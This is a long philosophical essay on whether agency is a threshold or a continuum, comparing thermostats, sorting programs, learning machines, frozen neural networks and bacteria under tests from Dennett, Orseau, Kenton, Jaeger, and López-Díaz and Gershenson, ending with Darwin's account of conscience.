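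In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict it by treating it as a rational believer, and that whether such predictions succeed is an objective matter. He accepted something from each of two views of belief. On one, whether a person has a particular belief is an internal fact that others can only guess at, like whether he has caught a virus. On the other, it is a matter of interpretation, like whether he has style or talent.

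Dennett saw only gradual steps between a simple thermostat and a true believer. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank if somebody replaced its thermometer with a float, so very little connects its internal states with temperature in particular. As engineers add sensors and ways of acting, the system fits fewer surroundings, and its states come to represent something more specific.

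The philosopher John Searle was unpersuaded. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy listed the three, and Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer. In 1980 he had argued that a theory of mind has to explain how things with minds differ from things without them, and that this difference can't depend on who is looking. He thought that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats is refuted by doing so.

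Searle worries that "belief" becomes empty if everything has beliefs. But McCarthy's rules exclude stones and cars, so the word still separates some things from others, though not in the way Searle wants. Searle also assumes that thermostats have no beliefs, which is the point in dispute. Later researchers tried to make progress by replacing "belief" with tests that people could carry out.

### Comparing two descriptions

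Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. It starts from a record of what a system has sensed and done. A "device" description of the system is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the two kinds of description are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

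P(agent) = A / (A + D).

Here A is the average probability that the agent descriptions assign to the observed behaviour, and D is the same average for the device descriptions. The average can give more weight to shorter descriptions.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle had four possible goals, one for each balloon. In the device descriptions, its next move depended on its last move and what was directly in front of it. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they published.

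| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path was stronger evidence of a goal than the straight one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a simple reaction to walls and empty squares was unlikely to lead there.

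On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The odds favoured the agent descriptions by about 700 trillion to 1 when they could include a change of goal. When each agent description had to keep a single goal, the odds favoured the device descriptions by about a trillion to 1. The triangle's moves were the same in both calculations, so the verdict depended on whether the observer allowed an agent to change goals.

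The method puts the thermostat on what Orseau and colleagues call the "knife edge", because its descriptions as a device and as an agent are about equally short. The device description is "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting". If they also predict equally well, the choice between them depends only on their length. Under Solomonoff's weighting, a description one bit shorter is twice as probable.

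Bubble sort, which swaps neighbouring numbers, counts as a device. If it starts with 4 3 2 1 and works from left to right, three different first swaps would bring the list equally close to being sorted, so the goal "get the list in order" gives the program's choice a probability of one third. The next three swaps each have a probability of one half, and the last two are forced. The goal therefore predicts the whole sequence with a probability of 1 in 24, while the program's rule predicts it with certainty. In a shuffled list of 100 numbers, about 50 first swaps are equally good, so the goal gives the program's first swap a probability of about 1 in 50. But an observer who saw only the finished lists would have no reason to prefer the rule to the goal.

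At the other extreme is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues say there is a strong case for describing it as an agent, because describing it as a device takes a large list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

That verdict depends on counting computation as well as program length, since a short training program can also describe a network that learned by playing itself. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing descriptions for their running time, but this does not count the planning in agent descriptions, so everything may look like an agent. They therefore suggest an extra penalty on agents, for example counting the length of a goal twice, though no experiment could show that two is the right number.

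### Reversing the effect of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that a method based only on what a system does might count a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, since it is then perfect for stopping the flow. The example is not a strong one, because "it stays where it is" is about as short as a device description can be. The general objection is better, because an observer who sees a system behave well in one situation can't tell from this whether it would do anything different in another.

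Their own definition is that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. One of their examples is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It goes where it intends 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

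0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. An experimenter who moves the cheese to the left 90 per cent of the time reverses these two figures. So does one who leaves the cheese alone but changes the ice, so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The experimenter then gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If it starts choosing left in both cases, it passes the test.

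The same kind of experiment can distinguish a goal from a means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. If the ice then stops affecting the mouse's choices, its position was only a means. A goal still affects the mouse's choices even when the experimenter has removed all the goal's further consequences.

The thermostat fails this test, because it doesn't change its rule when a cooler replaces the heater. But Kenton and colleagues point out that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat counts as an agent together with the process that created it. Similarly, they conclude that when a program learns from rewards, the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally isn't, because the policy can't change after training.

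Counting the creation process makes the test very easy to pass. A plumber who chose the rock in the pipe would have chosen a larger one for a wider pipe, so the rock and plumber together also pass. It seems more natural to call the plumber the agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude from such cases that much of a simple system's goal-directedness often comes from whatever made it.

Counting the training process as part of the system can also reveal influence that nobody intended. Suppose a program uses a model of the reader, which its developers fit to past clicks, to recommend articles he is likely to click on. If articles began to change readers' opinions in a different way, the clicks would change, then the model, and then the recommendations. The recommender, including its training, would be adapting to its influence on opinions, although its developers had only set out to predict clicks.

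### Language models with frozen parameters

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their definition of agency in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* on the one in *Discovering Agents*. They require a system to act towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat, whose designers have built the relationship into it, but credit language models with adapting to context. Developers usually freeze a language model's parameters after training, but its output still depends on the text it is given. A robotic gripper adapts more deeply, by updating its own parameters when one of its fingers becomes less responsive, and people can abandon a whole strategy for another.

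An experiment could test whether a particular frozen model adapts in the required sense. The experimenter would give the model a thermometer reading and two commands, one for heating and one for cooling, and would secretly swap the commands' effects halfway through. The model would pass if it swapped its commands in response to readings moving the wrong way, even though none of its parameters had changed. A pass would not contradict Kenton and colleagues, who say only that frozen policies generally fail.

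In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models use their abilities to reach the goal in their instructions. They estimated each model's abilities from subtasks, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. Most models fell short, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference. The measure distinguishes lacking an ability from not fully using it. It yields degrees, as one would expect on the continuity view, but it cannot show where pursuing a goal begins because it assumes that the model is already pursuing the goal to some extent.

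### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan and colleagues think that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency. The best poker player at a table may lose because of the cards, so results don't always show what a player is capable of. They look instead at how a system processes its input, and they require an agent to revise its own rules:

output = T(input), and next T = G(T, output).

T is the rule that turns input into output, and G is the rule for revising T. Systems in the lowest of the three classes have no memory. Those in the middle class have memory, but their T is fixed.

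To detect such changes, they fed simulated devices a wave that sped up from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles a second, and measured how strongly each device responded in successive four-second windows. The response strength was constant for the thermostat and settled in an ordinary memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past voltages. It kept changing in a memristor that adjusts its own sensitivity.

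In the simulation, however, a clock switches the thermostat between two fixed responses whatever its input, so it resembles a heater on a timer. We can therefore learn little about real thermostats from the simulation. A real thermostat also fits the lowest class poorly. Kagan and colleagues say that an observer can work out the input of a system in that class from its output, apart from noise, but somebody who sees that a heater is on can infer only that the room is below about 20.5°C, not whether it is at 19°C or 5°C.

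The boundary between the two higher classes is as unclear for the adaptive memristor as for the matchbox machine. If we count its sensitivity as part of its state, the device follows fixed equations, like an ordinary memristor. Kagan and colleagues' examples of the highest class also include recurrent neural networks, in which signals travel in loops. With frozen parameters, such a network has a changing state but a fixed rule.

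One remaining difference is that the adaptive memristor's sensitivity changes much more slowly than its other state, so the sensitivity acts almost like a fixed rule over short periods. Experimenters can measure both speeds, but someone still has to decide how slowly a variable must change to count as a rule.

### Definitions that set a higher minimum

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require much more. Their agents build a model of the world that includes themselves, use it to work out the likely consequences of different actions, and can reliably take the one with the highest expected value. In their example, someone deciding whether to walk to campus puts the chance of rain at 0.8. Exercise is worth 5 to her and getting wet costs 10, so walking has an expected value of

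0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3,

and she should take the bus if that is worth more than −3. To make the comparison, she has to copy her model of the situation and imagine a different action in each copy.

Adlam and colleagues say that a thermostat or a cell is "agent-like" only in a broad and metaphorical sense. They chose their concept of agency to study whether a purely quantum system could deliberate as people do, and they don't claim it is the only correct one. They argue that such a system couldn't deliberate in this way, because an unknown quantum state can't be copied.

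Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that agency requires five elements: perception, commitments, a sense of what matters now, limits on what the system may do, and feedback. A system that completely lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Among systems that have all five, agency comes in degrees. The paper is purely theoretical.

Miehling and colleagues similarly describe agency as a spectrum but exclude the thermostat from it. Both proposals set a minimum for agency and allow degrees above it, so accepting degrees of agency doesn't require attributing some to every simple program. But neither proposal gives evidence that anything changes suddenly at the minimum. A developer could add Ferreira's five elements to a program gradually, and deciding when the last one was present would be partly a matter of definition.

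### Four conditions and four choices

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published an influential definition of agency, which Abel and colleagues restate as four conditions. An agent must be an individual with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms that regulate its dealings with the world, and adapt what it does in light of them. Abel and colleagues argue that checking whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

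The most familiar case is the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. The stick may belong with the person or with the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. Similarly, the boundary of a program that learns through a neural network could include the whole network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers. This choice affects what the agent observes and controls, so it can change which policy is best.

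In a causal model, whether a system is the source of an action depends on which variables the modeller has included, although the source seems clear when a bird flaps its wings or a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while an equally accurate but coarser model contains one.

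It is even harder to decide whether a system has a goal, because almost any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C might have the goal of doing so, and a rock might have the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues also cite a standard result about inferring goals from behaviour, which is that the "goal" of valuing nothing is consistent with anything a system does, because all actions are then equally good.

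Whether a program adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. A program with a fixed table that gives one action for each situation adapts if changing its action when the situation changes is enough, but not if it must come to act differently in the same situation.

### Five systems compared

The table below applies the definitions to five systems. The sorting program is an ordinary bubble sort, and the learning program is the matchbox machine for noughts and crosses, including the person who adds and removes its beads. The frozen network has stopped learning. The bacterium is *Escherichia coli*, which alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. It also continually adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors to the background level.

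"S" marks a verdict stated in the source, and "I" marks one inferred by applying the source's test to a system on which it gives no verdict.

| Test | Thermostat | Sorting program | Learning program | Frozen network | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a goal describe it better than a rule? | Borderline (S) | No (I) | Depends when observation starts (I) | Yes, for AlphaGo's policy network (S) | Borderline (I) |
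| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No (S) | No (I) | Yes (I) | Generally no (S) | Mostly no (I) |
| Would it, together with the process that made it? | Yes (S) | Yes (I) | Yes (I) | Yes (S) | Yes, by natural selection (I) |
| Does it change its own rules? | No (S) | No (I) | Yes, if the beads are rules (I) | Recurrent: yes (S); others: no (I) | Yes (I) |
| Does it act, represent outcomes and adapt? | No (S) | No (I) | Weakly (I) | Language models: to a degree (S) | Unclear (I) |
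| Does it compare imagined outcomes? | No (S) | No (I) | No (I) | Not in a single pass (I) | No, like other cells (S) |
| Does it have goals of its own? | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) |

The last row follows the strict reading of Barandiaran and colleagues' third condition, under which a goal that belongs to a system's user isn't enough. Abel and colleagues have no row because their answer for every system would be that whether it is an agent depends on the frame.

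The matchbox machine's verdict in the first row is uncertain because it depends on what the observer has seen. Someone who has watched since the first game can use the short rule for beads to work out how likely the machine is to make each move. To do the same, an observer who sees only the trained machine would need to know the contents of about 300 boxes, and would do better to assume that it is trying to win or draw.

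The bacterium does poorly in the second row because its response to food is largely built in. If swimming towards sugar led it into danger, an individual bacterium would probably keep doing it. Its descendants might evolve to turn away, much as designers would make a different thermostat for a cooler.

Complexity predicts these verdicts poorly. AlphaGo's policy network has far more parts and stored information than 300 matchboxes, yet the matchboxes adapt to a change in the rules of their game and the network doesn't. The order of the systems also changes from row to row. The network ranks above the bacterium when the criterion is how to describe a system's behaviour, but below it when the criterion is whose goals it pursues. Anyone ranking all five systems on a single scale of agency must first decide which criterion matters most.

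### Whether frame-dependence favours either side

Frame-dependence threatens any unqualified version of either the threshold view or the continuity view. A line that moves with the observer is hardly a line in nature, but the claim that a thermostat has a small amount of agency needs a frame as much as the claim that it has none. Once somebody has fixed a frame, both views remain possible. For a thermostat or for Ashby's homeostat, which searched for new settings when he reversed a connection, there is a yes-or-no answer to whether the machine changes its settings when its actions have the opposite effect, while how quickly or how often a machine recovers is a matter of degree.

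If the probability that Orseau and colleagues calculate for a thermostat is 0.5, the two kinds of description fit it equally well. That doesn't make the thermostat half an agent. To treat the probability as a degree of agency, one would have to add the claim that a system is more of an agent the better a goal describes it.

Abel and colleagues show that each condition for agency requires a choice, but it doesn't follow that these choices are arbitrary, as they claim. For people who think agency is a fact about the system, this is a stronger reply than complaining that frames make agency a matter of perspective. Chocolate, for example, is poisonous to dogs in amounts that don't harm people, so whether it is poisonous depends on the animal and the dose, but toxicologists still can't give any answer they like.

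A person weighs more on the scales with Bohr's stick than without it, but that doesn't make weight subjective. We just have to specify whether the stick is included. Abel and colleagues expect this reply about boundaries and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. But a similar reply works for adaptation, because an experimenter can specify which change in behaviour would count, then reverse the heater and see whether it happens.

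Many goals are consistent with the same behaviour, so to choose between them we also need to compare how well they predict it. Suppose a triangle takes 20 steps to a balloon by the only shortest route, with four possible moves at each step. If it wants the balloon, this path is almost certain. If it values nothing, every move is equally good, so the path is still consistent with that supposed goal but has a chance of only 1 in 4²⁰, or about one in a trillion. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible principle for choosing frames.

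They could answer that predictions are useful only to a particular observer. McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs all concerned the limits of human knowledge, and Orseau and colleagues let the starting weights depend on what the observer knows and can compute. A being that could follow every molecule would predict a woman's trip to the station without mentioning that she wanted a ticket.

Dennett answered that such a being would miss a real pattern. The woman could have paid by card or in cash, at the machine or at the counter, and the molecules would have moved differently in each case, but she would have ended up with the same ticket. An experimenter could break the machine to see whether she would go to the counter instead, and the result wouldn't depend on how well anyone can calculate.

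This is a good defence of the idea that goal-seeking is a fact about a system, but it doesn't show which fact counts as agency. Every test in the table could be objective, and they would still give different verdicts on the matchboxes and the bacterium. Realists therefore need a reason to prefer one test to the others. Many choose the last test in the table, arguing that a system has goals of its own only if it has to keep itself in existence.

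## The argument that agency needs a living organisation

A bacterium maintains itself by making its own parts. Its membrane keeps its enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) inside the cell, and some of those enzymes make the fats that form the membrane. Its ribosomes assemble all its proteins, including the more than fifty that go into each new ribosome. A thermostat doesn't make its own parts, so if its sensor breaks, somebody has to replace it.

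The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this self-production autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". On the organisational view, a bacterium is an agent because it produces itself, and no present program is an agent, however large, because none does this. A data centre may store trillions of adjustable numbers, but people make its chips and replace the ones that fail.

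### A circle of production

Self-production requires a property that biologists call organisational closure. Jaeger and colleagues define this to mean that each process in a system is generated by another process in the system and helps to generate at least one other. The closure applies only to production, and a cell still needs food and energy from outside to survive.

A more exact version separates processes from constraints. A constraint steers a process without changing during it, as an enzyme steers a reaction. A cell has closure if its constraints steer its chemistry so that it rebuilds those constraints. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that this takes time. An enzyme may act on hundreds of molecules a second, but it eventually decays, and the cell has to replace it before too many others fail.

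A thermostat's feedback is also circular, but its switch, heater and room only affect one another and don't make one another. A candle flame comes closer to making what it depends on, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. But it doesn't make the wax or the wick, and Jaeger and colleagues exclude flames and hurricanes because they don't manufacture themselves.

Proponents argue that closure gives a cell a goal of its own. The cell's activity continues only if it keeps rebuilding the cell, so events can be good or bad for the cell by a standard that comes from its own organisation. The 20°C set on a thermostat is a standard for the people in the room, since the thermostat itself is no worse off at 15°C.

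The step from persistence to purpose needs more support than this. A candle flame also goes out if it stops melting wax, and hardly anyone thinks it has the goal of burning. Unlike the flame, the cell makes its own constraints, but it isn't obvious why that should make persistence a goal rather than just a result. Organisms also do things that shorten their lives. Pacific salmon stop eating, swim upriver, spawn and die, so the success of their journey can't be judged by whether they survive it. Jaeger and colleagues treat survival only as the lower bound of an organism's norms, and acknowledge that nobody fully understands how its other norms are connected to survival.

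They take their idea of complexity from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who called a system complex if it contains at least one circle of production of this kind, and simple if it doesn't. By this definition a bacterium is complex and a data centre is simple. An organism becomes simple when it dies, even though its molecules are almost exactly the same just before and just after. Counting parts, stored information or program length would not distinguish the living organism from the dead one.

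### The argument from relevance

Jaeger and colleagues also argue from what they call relevance realisation, the ability to pick out what matters in a situation. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Organisms live in a "large world", where clues are scarce and ambiguous and few problems are well defined.
2. Solving a problem by rules takes a definite goal, a set of possible actions and a way of telling which features matter. An organism therefore has to settle what is relevant before it can apply any rules.
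3. All organisms manage this, including bacteria.
4. No algorithm can do it in general, because an algorithm always works within a frame that somebody has defined in advance.
5. Settling what is relevant is therefore not an entirely algorithmic process.
6. Agency depends on settling what is relevant, so agency isn't computation, and a machine that only runs algorithms isn't an agent.

The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, since someone who thinks organisms are a kind of computer could accept the first three. Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from a kitchen. It must take account of a wet floor but can ignore the floor's colour, unless a darker patch shows where it is wet. Jaeger and colleagues argue that there is no complete list of features that might matter, and that relevant features have no property in common by which a program could recognise them. A program that searched for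 them would first have to determine where to search. That is another problem of relevance, which would need another program, and so on without end.

But this regress would stop organisms too, unless something ends it, and in bacteria evolution does. *Escherichia coli* steers with five kinds of receptor and inherits its response to each. Jaeger and colleagues themselves describe such responses as "evolved habits", and say that a bacterium can develop new internal models only through natural selection. So the individual bacterium also works within a frame that existed before it did. If inheriting a frame counts as settling what is relevant, it is hard to see why receiving one from a programmer doesn't. If it doesn't count, the third premise is false for bacteria.

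The words "in general" cause a further problem, because the argument works only if organisms have the ability that algorithms lack. Organisms cope with most of the situations they usually meet, but none can cope with every situation. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a natural beach this is over the sea, but where there is a road behind the beach they may crawl towards the streetlights.

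A defender can reply that the two frames serve different purposes, since the bacterium's receptors help keep it alive while a spam filter's settings serve its user. The difference is real, but it comes from the bacterium's self-production. So for bacteria, the argument from relevance depends on the earlier argument about goals and adds little support of its own.

### Simulating a cell and building one

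Computationalists, who think that agency and cognition are forms of computation, can object that a program lacks nothing if it can reproduce everything an organism does. Jaeger and colleagues answer that this confuses a model with the thing it models, because a program can imitate a process that is not itself a computation.

Simulating a process does not always reproduce it, and for many processes it doesn't. A simulated storm leaves the computer dry. But a program that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, and a simulated thermostat can control a real room if somebody connects it to a sensor and a heater. Whether a simulated agent could be a real one therefore depends on whether agency is more like wetness or more like addition. If agency requires self-production, it is more like wetness, because a simulated cell makes no real enzymes. Engineers might or might not be able to build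 a machine that really produced itself, and this argument doesn't settle that.

Rosen claimed that no program could fully capture a self-producing system, but in 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues expressed his model in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for computation. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result but say that Rosen's claim about computability missed the point. They emphasise what the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr calls the "starting problem". Each part of a cell needs other parts to make it, so none can begin work unless the rest are already there. A program that calculates this circular dependence doesn't have to build anything before it starts.

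Living cells avoid the starting problem because they come from other cells. The problem is a serious obstacle to building a cell from scratch, but it doesn't prove that nobody can, since an engineer might make the parts separately and then assemble them.

In a blog review of Jaeger and colleagues, López-Díaz objected that they had considered only conventional computers. He suggested that networks of automata working in parallel could avoid the circularity, and concluded that life is "hypercomputational", meaning beyond what a Turing machine can do. But a single ordinary processor can imitate many working in parallel, and ordinary programs can already change their own rules. López-Díaz also concedes much of their argument, because if life needs more than any Turing machine can do, Jaeger and colleagues are right about every computer that anyone has built.

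### Programs that find what matters

Learning programs challenge the fourth premise more directly. A spam filter may start with 50,000 words and learn that a few hundred of them are good signs of junk mail, without anyone specifying which. Jaeger and colleagues reply that people still chose the measure of success. They say a program that can switch between several frames merely has one larger frame that somebody defined in advance. They regard "wanting" as a metaphor when applied to programs that learn from reward, because the target comes from outside the program.

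This reply applies less well to the replicating programs that arose from random code, because the experimenters rewarded nothing. They did choose the programming language, so the programs were still in a small, predefined world. A stronger reason for excluding the programs is that they copied only their code, while the computer that ran it depended on people for repairs and electricity. The argument therefore again depends mostly on the requirement that an agent produce itself.

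Jaeger developed this point in a 2024 companion paper, *Artificial Intelligence Is Algorithmic Mimicry*. Engineers isolate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. He argued that living things have no such separation between their symbolic and physical sides. A cell's DNA, for example, carries instructions for making the machinery that reads and copies it. The contrast fits present computers well, but the separation in them results from how people design them and could change.

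### The charge of circularity

Jaeger and colleagues use relevance to explain agency, but they say that a system needs goals of its own before anything can be relevant to it. A critic could fairly say that they have assumed the agency they set out to explain.

They try to avoid the circle by starting with closure, which they can describe in terms of enzymes and membranes without mentioning goals. Closure is supposed to produce the first goal, staying alive. Relevance then depends on that goal, and more elaborate forms of agency depend on relevance. This works only if the step from persistence to purpose is sound.

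Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes a dilemma for accounts like this. If closure and the mechanisms behind it explain everything an organism does, the word "agency" is superfluous, but if goals explain something more, they may look like an unexplained extra ingredient in nature. Fulda proposes identifying agents first by their behaviour, then using closure to explain what makes that behaviour possible.

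A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left when the gazelle does, and would have turned right if the gazelle had. An amoeba hunting a paramecium behaves similarly, using very different machinery. Describing only the cheetah's muscles and the amoeba's molecules would miss the goal that the two hunts share.

Fulda agrees that guided missiles and thermostats are goal-directed. Fulda's only reason for denying that they are agents is that designers set their goals. But explanations in terms of goals work for both these machines and organisms, so their success can't show that organisms are special, and the line between agents and machines depends entirely on where the goals come from.

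### Whether agency explains anything in biology

DiFrisco and Gawne reject the idea that all organisms have a special kind of agency. In a 2025 journal article, they argued that complex feedback mechanisms, acting at several scales and shaped by natural selection, explain organisms' behaviour better than agency does. They found no evidence that thinking in terms of agency could advance experimental research.

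*E. coli* swimming towards sugar illustrates their point. A chain of proteins carries signals from the cell's sugar receptors to its motors. A biologist who understands this chain can predict what will happen if a mutation disables one of the proteins, and calling the cell an agent doesn't improve the prediction.

López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that an untestable concept of agency would be an empty label. They reply that agency refers specifically to the fact that an organism itself builds, maintains and revises the parts it uses to sense and act. DiFrisco and Gawne could agree that bacteria build their own receptors and still ask what the word "agency" adds to that fact. To support their reply, López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore need experiments in which this kind of organisation makes a measurable difference.

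### Four conditions that can come apart

López-Díaz and Gershenson try to make such experiments possible by dividing the subject into four conditions.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Rebuilds the constraints that keep it going, using matter and energy from outside | A whirlpool, which has order but doesn't make its own constraints |
| Goal-directedness | Compensates for disturbances in ways that keep it viable | A machine whose target comes from its designer |
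| Agency | Adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures, using internal structures that it maintains itself | Fixed feedback between variables that a designer chose |
| Open-endedness | Changes which variables, senses and actions matter to it | A system that only adjusts settings within a fixed set of options |

They draw these distinctions by deleting relations from a diagram of a complete cell. Without sensing and response, the system still makes itself, so it is autonomous but not an agent. Without separate instructions such as genes, it has to store information in the structure of its materials, where it is harder to revise. If they also break the circle of production, earlier products can still affect later reactions, which leaves a kind of memory without autonomy. The simplest case is a single reaction that turns A into B.

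One diagram ranks above another only if it keeps all the other's relations. If each has a relation that the other lacks, neither ranks higher, so this is a partial order. It doesn't measure complexity or describe a sequence that evolution had to follow. For example, a virus can replicate and a machine can pursue an assigned goal, both without autonomy.

To test for closure, an experimenter first specifies the behaviour, boundary and timescale to study. The experimenter then identifies the slower structures that steer faster processes, and maps which parts produce or repair which others. Next, the experimenter disables a part to see whether this impairs the behaviour and whether the system can restore the part without outside help. Finally, the experimenter repeats the analysis with other reasonable boundaries and timescales.

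López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose six measures. One of them, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns the parts that connect signals to their effects, such as receptors:

SCI = Σ W(i)·a(i)·b(i) / Σ W(i).

W(i) is how important part i is to keeping the system viable. The value of a(i) is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the part, and b(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Otherwise each is 0. Suppose a robot depends on a camera with weight 5, a touch sensor with weight 3 and a wheel controller with weight 2, and the touch sensor is the only one it can make. Its index is 3/10, or 0.3. A thermostat scores 0, and a bacterium that makes all its own receptors would score 1.

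In López-Díaz and Gershenson's test for anticipation, researchers check whether knowing a system's internal state improves predictions of how well it will remain viable, and whether disrupting that state specifically damages its ability to take the future into account when it acts. A greenhouse controller that uses a weather forecast to protect its own battery from frost might pass both parts, although engineers built it. López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore say that no single measure is enough, and that a claim of agency needs evidence of anticipation, closure and a close link between sensing and acting.

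So far they have predicted results for several kinds of system but not measured them. They say the theory would lose support if systems they class as strongly agentive only ever adjusted settings within fixed wiring, and that the measures would be too permissive if simple chemical compartments scored as strong agents.

These tests also reintroduce some choices by the observer, such as where to draw the system's boundary. Following 2026 work by Jaeger and Marcus Neustetter, López-Díaz and Gershenson call the criteria "perspectival" but deny that this makes them arbitrary.

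### Thresholds and borderline cases

Jaeger and colleagues draw a sharp line between living things, whose organisation makes them agents, and non-living things, but they see only differences of degree among the living. They write that the difference between a bacterium avoiding a toxin and a person weighing up options is "merely one of complexity". But they also say that cognition, as distinct from agency, begins when an organism's interactions with its surroundings pass a "certain threshold of intricacy".

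Closure may need a minimum of complexity. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a bacterium with a pared-down synthetic genome of 473 genes and about 531,000 DNA letters, or about 133 kilobytes at two bits per letter. The genome doesn't specify the whole cell, because the researchers had to put it into an existing cell that could use it. Many programs are far longer than this genome but have no closure, so passing the minimum, whatever it is, isn't enough for closure.

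The boundary may also be less sharp than Jaeger and colleagues suggest. They cite a simulation by Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran in which a self-producing system passed through a state in which it was still alive but would die unless conditions changed. Living things also differ in how much they make for themselves. *Carsonella ruddii*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of sap-feeding insects, has lost many genes that free-living bacteria need. It is hard to say how much a host can provide before a bacterium no longer counts as producing itself.

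Viruses depend on their hosts even more than *Carsonella* does. López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count a virus by itself as autonomous, because it can't rebuild the machinery it needs to continue, though it can take part in agent-like processes inside a host. They also discuss artificial compartments that Katla and colleagues described in 2025, which grow and reproduce without being alive. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect these compartments to score low on closure and anticipation, so reproduction alone wouldn't make them agents. They leave most of the verdicts open for xenobots, small constructs that researchers build from living frog cells.

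The two groups disagree about machines. Jaeger and colleagues call purely algorithmic systems that think and act like people a "pipe dream". They accept that a person working with a computer may form a larger system with abilities that neither has alone, but they attribute any agency in it to the person. López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that a non-living system could be an agent if it had the right organisation. In their view, a large language model by itself doesn't qualify, because it doesn't maintain its hardware or energy supply. But it could be a component of a larger machine that maintained both, and the whole machine would then be the candidate for agency.

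The argument from self-production and the argument from relevance conflict over a hypothetical factory that mines its own metals, makes its own chips, generates its own power and replaces every part that wears out, all under the control of an ordinary program. The first implies that the factory has a goal of its own if a bacterium does, while the second implies that it is not an agent, because an algorithm controls it. A defender of the organisational view who accepts both arguments would have to give one up or show that no such factory could keep itself going.

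## Moral sense: a product of high intelligence or an extension of simpler conduct

Arguments about the origins of morality often fail to distinguish between cooperating with others, judging actions right or wrong, and being a moral patient, something that can be wronged. Each can occur without the others. An ant that feeds a hungry nestmate is cooperating, but biologists can explain this without supposing that it thinks sharing is right. A hermit who helps nobody can still judge that a massacre he reads about was wrong. A newborn baby neither cooperates nor judges, but its interests still count. A factory that mined its own metals and replaced every worn part might have a goal of its own, but it wouldn't follow that the factory could tell right from wrong or be wronged by someone who wrecked it.

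### Darwin's swallow

The best-known argument that conscience comes with intellect is Darwin's account of moral judgment. In *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), he thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was nearly as well developed as ours.

Darwin's explanation depended on memory. A social animal always feels some attachment to its companions, whereas hunger or anger is strong for a short time and then hard to recall vividly. A hungry man steals food because his hunger is stronger than his sympathy for the owner. An hour later the hunger has gone, but he still feels the sympathy and still cares what other people think of him. He can't help remembering what he did, so he compares the two motives, regrets the theft and resolves to act differently. Darwin called this conscience,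 which "looks backwards, and serves as a guide for the future".

Swallows sometimes abandon a late brood when the time comes to migrate. Darwin imagined the remorse a mother would feel at the end of her journey if she couldn't stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her urge to migrate has a strength of 8 in autumn and 1 after she arrives in Africa, while her attachment to the chicks stays at 5. She leaves because the urge is stronger. If she could remember the chicks after she arrived, she would find her attachment far stronger than her remaining urge to migrate. A program could make this comparison in one line. The swallow lacks the memory that would keep bringing the chicks back to mind. In people, Darwin added, language lets the community say how each member ought to behave, and habit strengthens the tendency to obey.

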